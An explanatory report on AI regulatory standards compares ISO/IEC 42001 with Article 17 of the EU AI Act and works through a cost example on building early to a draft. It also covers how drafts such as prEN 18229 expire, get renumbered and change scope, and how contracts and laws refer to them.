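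Modulos, which sells AI governance software, writes that companies across Europe were pursuing the certificate as their strategy for the AI Act. They had some warning that this might not work, because according to Smith, the European Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the standard was not fully aligned with the final Act. The Commission later assessed the standard for Article 17 and ruled it unsuitable because of "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and the purpose of the management system.

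An example shows the difference over risk. A company finds that its system for ranking job applicants wrongly rejects some qualified older people. It expects complaints to cost €20,000 a year and a fix to cost €200,000. If risk means risk to the company's objectives, managers could accept the problem. Under the Act, the harm to the applicants' rights matters even if none of them complains. ISO/IEC 42001 requires companies to assess effects on individuals and society, so a certified company should at least notice the harm, but the standard leaves it considerable freedom in how to respond.

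The two systems also have different objects. ISO/IEC 42001 asks whether an organisation manages AI responsibly, while Article 17 asks whether its procedures make each high-risk system comply with the law. Naderi and colleagues compare the standard with what Article 17 needs:

| Article 17 needs | ISO/IEC 42001 provides |
|---|---|
| A strategy for legal compliance | No equivalent |
| Design controls and testing for each system | Requirements for the company's processes, with a choice of controls |
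| Procedures for managing data | Controls that the company can select |
| Monitoring of systems after sale | Evaluation of the organisation's performance |
| Reporting of serious incidents | No equivalent |
| Communication with authorities | No equivalent |

The same slides show a high overlap with EN 18286 on leadership, planning, staff competence and internal review, so companies that were certified early already have much of the general management structure. They still have to add the evidence for each system.

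Countries approved ISO/IEC 42001 through ISO and IEC as a standard for managing AI before the text of the EU AI Act was final, so their approval could not show that the standard met the Act. For a company preparing for Article 17 of the Act in November 2025, the unapproved draft prEN 18286 was probably a better guide than ISO/IEC 42001, although neither gave a presumption of conformity.

### Building early or waiting

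Consider a provider in November 2025 that plans to launch a new recruitment system in September 2026. It can start building its quality system to prEN 18286 in December, or wait for the final text, which it expects a year later. All the figures here are invented:

- The quality system has 40 procedures and takes nine months to build.
- Each procedure has a 25% chance of needing rework because the final text differs, at a cost of €6,000.
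- Comparing the draft with the final text costs €10,000.
- Each month of delay to the launch costs €50,000 in lost profit.

The expected rework costs 40 × 25% × €6,000 = €60,000, and the comparison brings the extra cost of building early to €70,000. If the Act's high-risk rules apply from August 2026 as planned, waiting delays the launch by 12 months and costs €600,000. If the EU postpones the rules, the provider can launch on time even if it waits.

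| | Rules apply in August 2026 | EU postpones the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Build to the draft now | €70,000 | €70,000 |
| Wait for the final text | €600,000 | €0 |

The provider should start now if the chance that the original date holds is above 70,000 ÷ 600,000, or about 12%. On 19 November the Commission proposed a delay. Even if the provider gave the proposal an 80% chance of becoming law in time, it should still start now, because the original date would have a 20% chance of holding.

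The decision depends mainly on the legal deadline and the cost of missing it, and less on how stable the draft is. If every procedure needed rework, building early would cost €250,000, and the provider should still do it if the original date had a better than 42% chance of holding. If each month of delay cost only €10,000, waiting would cost at most €120,000, and the provider should wait unless the original date had at least a 58% chance of holding.

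The provider could also build directly from Article 17, without the draft. If half of its procedures then needed rework to match the final standard, the extra cost would be €130,000. On these figures the draft, which costs about €150, saves €60,000. But the saving disappears if the draft is no better a guide to the final text than the provider's own lawyers.

The provider can reduce the risk further by starting with the procedures that the Act largely dictates, such as incident reporting. It can then build half the system by mid-April with little risk of rework. By then it will know the result of the enquiry and more about the proposed delay, and it can stop or continue without missing its launch date.

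The EU postponed the rules in July 2026, and the final standard came out earlier than expected. A provider that waited would have saved money, but in November 2025 waiting was a large risk.

### Drafts that harden into practice

This calculation leaves out the effect of early users on everyone else. If 100 providers had built to the draft, changing one procedure could cost them €600,000 in total. They would then have a reason to ask their national bodies to oppose the change, even if it protected job applicants better. Consultants who had sold training on the old text might also oppose it. A draft can therefore become normal practice before any country has approved it, and large companies would have the most influence over that practice because they can most easily afford to start early.

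The usual reply is that a standard improves when people try to use it. An engineer who has to write a procedure from a clause will quickly notice if it doesn't specify who must approve a model update, which a committee member who only reads the clause might miss.

The reply is convincing for problems that appear on a careful first attempt, but less so for those that appear in operation. According to CMS, the public consultation on prEN 18286 ran from 30 October to 27 December 2025. That was enough time for a gap analysis, but the provider in the example would have been less than a month into a nine-month project. Its experience of running the system could only have influenced a later edition.

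Countries rejected the October text of prEN 18286 within three months, despite its early use. The danger of relying on a draft is probably greater when it stays in circulation for years. Companies have had almost two years, for example, to build procedures around NIST's unfinished guidance on misuse risk.

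## How drafts are changed, cancelled or withdrawn

NIST has no fixed deadline for finishing a public draft, so its guidance on misuse risk can stay in draft indefinitely. Most standards bodies do set time limits, and a draft that companies already use can expire when it reaches them. It can also continue under another number, in another committee or with different contents.

### Time limits and expiry

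| Draft | Time limit | Who ends it | What happens to the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC preliminary work item | 24 months to become a formal proposal | ISO or IEC, automatically | It stays in the committee's files |
| ISO/IEC project | 36 months to reach the final ballot | ISO or IEC, automatically | Working texts stay private; buyers keep any enquiry draft |
| CEN-CENELEC work item | Target dates for each stage | The committee or the technical boards | Working texts stay private; buyers keep any enquiry draft |
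| IEEE project | Four years, unless IEEE extends the authorisation | The IEEE Standards Association's board | Participants keep their copies, but the text has no official standing |
| Internet-Draft | Six months | Nobody; it expires unless the authors post a new version | It stays in a public archive |
| NIST public draft | None | NIST | Old versions usually stay online |

The ISO/IEC limits are in the edition of the Directives that took effect in October 2026. Slides from JISC/JSA (2026), Japan's national body and its standards association, quote the rules. A project must also reach the enquiry six months before its limit, so in practice the first deadline comes after 30 months.

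A list of new proposals from ISO (2026) puts ISO/IEC 26582, an SC 42 project on checking whether an AI system functions correctly, on the 36-month track. If the 36 months began when the ballot on the proposal closed, on 30 April 2026, the draft would have to enter the enquiry by the end of October 2028 and reach the final ballot by the end of April 2029. ISO would cancel the project if it missed either date without an extension, even if every country still wanted the standard.

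In ISO27001security's *Updated ISO/IEC Directives*, a long-time member of the ISO/IEC security committee expects the tighter limits to affect how committees plan their work and what kind of standards they produce. Committees are likely to drop disputed material to save the rest. JTC 21 has already done something similar, though without an automatic deadline. ETUC reported in December 2025 that Working Group 2 had set aside contributions on a catalogue of AI risks to finish the risk management standard sooner, and would take them up as a separate project in 2026.

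IEEE's limit is less strict in practice. IEEE began work on IEEE 7009, its standard on fail-safe design for autonomous systems, in 2017 and published it in 2024, so the project must have run past its original authorisation.

Expiry has the least effect at the IETF. In 1996 Martijn Koster submitted an Internet-Draft on robots.txt, the file in which a website lists the pages that automated crawlers should avoid. The draft expired the following year, but search companies kept using the method, and the IETF did not publish a standard for it until 2022. The IETF's AI Preferences group is now drafting a way for website owners to state, in robots.txt and elsewhere, whether developers may train AI on their content. The group planned to finish its drafts by August 2025 but missed that date. The next version of a draft may define the categories of use differently, so a company that adopts one should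 record the two-digit version number at the end of its name.

NIST also numbers its public drafts. The second draft of AI 800-1 replaced the first in January 2025, so if a company cites only "NIST's draft on misuse risk", readers cannot tell which draft it used.

### Projects that moved or stalled

Public catalogues usually show when a project ended but not why. ISO marks an abandoned project with the sub-stage 98, so 30.98 means it ended at the committee stage. Work on the subject can continue after a project is abandoned. For example, ISO/IEC deleted the single functional safety project in May 2024, but the subject continued in the separate parts of TS 22440.

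The standards on testing AI have a similar history. An early Portail Qualité list shows TS 29119-11, on testing AI systems, as a committee draft. A later list shows the same number as an approved work item, which is an earlier stage, so the project had apparently restarted. The ISO/IEC 42119 series now covers the subject. The later list also includes TS 17847, on verification and validation, which is now the title of TS 42119-3. Someone who searched only for the old numbers could easily conclude that ISO and IEC had dropped the work.

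Projects also move between committees. JTC 21 once planned a European standard on AI-enhanced nudging, the use of AI to steer people's choices. By July 2026 the subject was on SC 42's list as ISO/IEC 25029 and no longer among JTC 21's main projects. The move left no gap in the AI Act standards, because nudging is not one of the ten subjects in the Commission's request. But it changed who decides, since countries outside Europe can vote on the international text and Europe's population-weighted count does not apply.

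In 2024 JTC 21 declined to develop its risk management and trustworthiness standards jointly with ISO and IEC because of what ETUC called the "specificities of the European context". The decision is one of the few with a published reason, and it fits the Commission's position that a harmonised standard may build on an international one only if the two are compatible in purpose and approach.

Other projects continue without a result. A checklist for AI risk management, planned as a technical report, was on Portail Qualité's early list and was still a draft in July 2026. The checklist would impose no requirements, so a delay to it matters much less than a delay to the risk management standard.

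Some apparent downgrades are probably clerical errors. In February 2026 ETUC listed ISO/IEC 23282, on evaluating language-processing systems, as a technical report. But the same entry mentions requirements, which a technical report is not allowed to contain. The November 2025 newsletter and the July 2026 list from Portail Qualité also both describe it as a full standard.

### How prEN 18229-2 changed its subject

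In 2024 prEN 18229 was a single draft on the trustworthiness of AI systems. It was meant to cover five of the ten subjects in the Commission's request, according to *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, a call for experts from StandICT.eu, an EU programme that funds standards work. JTC 21 circulated the draft to national experts on 12 November 2024 and gave them until 10 December to comment (StandICT.eu's *Provide comments on WD prEN AI Trustworthiness Framework* (2024)).

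JTC 21 then divided the draft several times.

| Date | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 | Part 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Logging, transparency, human oversight | Accuracy and robustness | – | – | – |
| March 2026 | Probably logging alone | Accuracy and robustness | Transparency and human oversight | – | – |
| July 2026 | Logging | Transparency | Human oversight | – | – |
| August 2026 | Logging | Transparency | Human oversight | Accuracy | Robustness |

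ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a catalogue entry from Serbia's national body, shows the March arrangement and dates the approval of the new Part 3 to 11 March. DIN, the German body, registered human oversight as a separate project on 29 May (DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*). In July, Portail Qualité's list of main projects omitted accuracy and robustness, although the working group had finished its text on them early in the year. They returned on 4 August, when DIN registered accuracy as Part 4 and robustness as Part 5.

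JTC 21 has not given a public reason for these changes, but separate parts have practical advantages. The part on logging could go to enquiry in May without waiting for the others. If countries reject the part on human oversight, the part on transparency can still go ahead. The Commission can also assess each part on its own.

The contents may have changed as well as the numbers. The original scope covered "high-level horizontal requirements" and a method for adapting them to particular sectors. The scopes that ETUC reported in November 2025 cover "requirements" and do not mention such a method. The new wording may be a response to the Commission, which earlier that year had found problems with the level of detail in the drafts.

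Even the internal project number does not reliably identify a draft's subject. An older DIN entry lists JT021047 as the project on accuracy and robustness. A newer DIN entry keeps that number and the old title, but its abstract describes a document on transparency. The newer entry also offers a draft with the old title, dated January 2027, so a buyer who wants accuracy tests could order a text on what to tell users.

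Drafts and newsletters also contain numbering errors. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the logging draft that went to enquiry in May 2026, is numbered prEN 18229-1 on its cover but "prEN 18226-1" in its page headers. ETUC's November 2025 newsletter calls the international logging draft both ISO/IEC 24970 and ISO/IEC 29470.

A citation should therefore give the title as well as the number, stage and date. Some national bodies add another identifier. BSI labels its copy of the logging draft 26/30504922 DC and dates it 28 May 2026 (BSI's *BS EN 18229-1 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026)). That label belongs to one version, so it still identifies the text if JTC 21 renumbers the series again.

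### When the Commission's request expires

The Commission's request for the AI Act standards expires on 28 February 2027. Its expiry will not cancel any project, because CEN and CENELEC can still finish a draft and publish it as an ordinary European standard. But a harmonised standard has to be based on a Commission request, and it is not clear that this one would be enough if it expired before the standard was approved. The Commission says in its 2025 decision that it set the expiry date to provide legal certainty about the request's validity, so providers should not count on an expired one.

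Several drafts are likely to be late. The usual enquiry and formal vote together take 20 weeks, so a draft had to enter the enquiry by 11 October 2026 to complete both before the request expires, even with no time spent on comments. If the working group needed 12 weeks for comments, as it did for EN 18286, the enquiry had to open by 19 July.

The logging part could be ready in time. Its enquiry opened in late May, and if it follows the same timetable as EN 18286, its formal vote would end in early January 2027. The parts on accuracy and robustness probably cannot be ready in time, because they became separate projects only in August and DIN's entries for them do not list a draft. Even if JTC 21 skipped the formal vote, their enquiries would have to open by 6 December 2026.

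The Commission will probably extend or replace the request. In 2025 it replaced the first request with one that set later dates, because the subjects were complex and new. It also asked CEN and CENELEC to report promptly if they needed more time. The postponed high-risk rules start to apply nine months after the request expires, so the Commission would have little reason to let it lapse while the standards were nearly ready.

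A provider building to one of the late drafts has to plan for the draft changing before approval. Until the Commission acts, the provider also has to plan for the possibility that the approved standard will need a new request before it can give a presumption of conformity.

### Withdrawal after approval

Approved standards can also be withdrawn or replaced. ISO and IEC review each standard at least every five years, when national bodies vote to confirm, revise or withdraw it. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is due for review by the end of 2028. CEN and CENELEC also review their standards every five years. IEEE makes a standard inactive after ten years unless it has been revised. The IETF never changes a published RFC, but a later RFC can make it obsolete.

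More often a new edition replaces the old one, or an amendment changes part of it. In late 2025 countries approved an amendment on generative AI to ISO/IEC 22989, the international vocabulary for AI, and SC 42 was planning another on AI agents. A company may keep using a withdrawn edition, and a contract can still require it, but certification bodies normally move their clients to the new edition by a fixed date.

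In the EU, the standards bodies withdraw the standard itself, while the Commission withdraws the reference to it in the Official Journal. Suppose the Commission has cited the 2026 edition of EN 18286, and CEN and CENELEC replace it with a second edition in 2029. Companies that follow the 2026 edition keep the presumption of conformity until the Commission removes its reference. The new edition gives companies that presumption only once the Commission cites it. The Commission often lets the two references overlap for a while to give companies time to change.

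The Commission can also remove or restrict a reference after a formal objection, even if CEN and CENELEC still consider the standard sound. From the date of removal, a provider would have to show compliance another way.

### Dated and undated references

A standard can make parts of another document compulsory by referring to it. The logging draft states the usual rule that a dated reference covers only the edition cited, while an undated one covers the latest edition, including any amendments. An undated reference to ISO/IEC 22989 would therefore include the new definitions for generative AI as soon as ISO and IEC published them, but a dated reference to the original 2022 text would not.

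A dated reference is predictable but can leave a company following an outdated text. An undated reference keeps the requirements current, but another committee can change them without asking anyone who relies on the document containing the reference.

References to drafts are harder to handle. The logging draft refers to the quality management standard, the international logging standard and the risk management standard, all of which were unfinished in May 2026. Each reference has a dash in place of the year because the edition had not yet been published. The quality management standard, EN 18286, has since come out, so readers can follow that reference. But if JTC 21 cancelled prEN 18228, on risk management, some of the logging requirements would depend on a standard that did not exist. The drafters would have to copy the missing material into the logging standard or remove the reference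 before publication.

The rule in the logging draft covers references inside that document. A court interpreting a contract will usually try to work out what the parties meant. Suppose a customer signed a contract in November 2025 for a system that ranks job applicants, and the contract referred to prEN 18229-2.

| Wording of the contract | Likely meaning after August 2026 |
|---|---|
| "prEN 18229-2" | Disputed: accuracy and robustness when the parties signed, transparency now |
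| "the latest version of prEN 18229-2" | Transparency, unless the rest of the contract points to accuracy |
| "prEN 18229-2, Accuracy and robustness, draft of November 2025" | The old text, if the parties can still produce it |
| "EN 18229-2, once published" | The future standard on transparency |

If the clause said that the supplier must "test the system's accuracy under prEN 18229-2", the customer would have a good argument that the parties meant the old text. But that text was a confidential working draft, so the customer might never have seen it and the supplier might not be allowed to attach it to the contract. The parties would do better to write the test and the required result into the contract in their own words, so that the duty remains even if the draft is cancelled or withdrawn.

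The 2025 standardisation request appears to contain a wrong reference. It repeals the first AI request, Decision C(2023)3215 of 22 May 2023, but one article says that if CEN and CENELEC decline the new request, Decision C(2019) 4281 "in its version of 22 May 2023" continues to apply. The number seems to come from another decision, and a reader can tell that the Commission meant the first AI request only because the date matches. The mistake had no effect because CEN and CENELEC accepted the new request.

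Laws differ in how they treat later versions of the documents they cite. When a US federal agency incorporates a document into a regulation by reference, only the edition it approved becomes binding, and the agency must amend the regulation to adopt a new one. Texas's AI law always refers to the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile, but it has no provision for what happens if NIST withdraws the Profile without replacing it. In that case, a company could argue that the last version still counts, or switch to another recognised framework.
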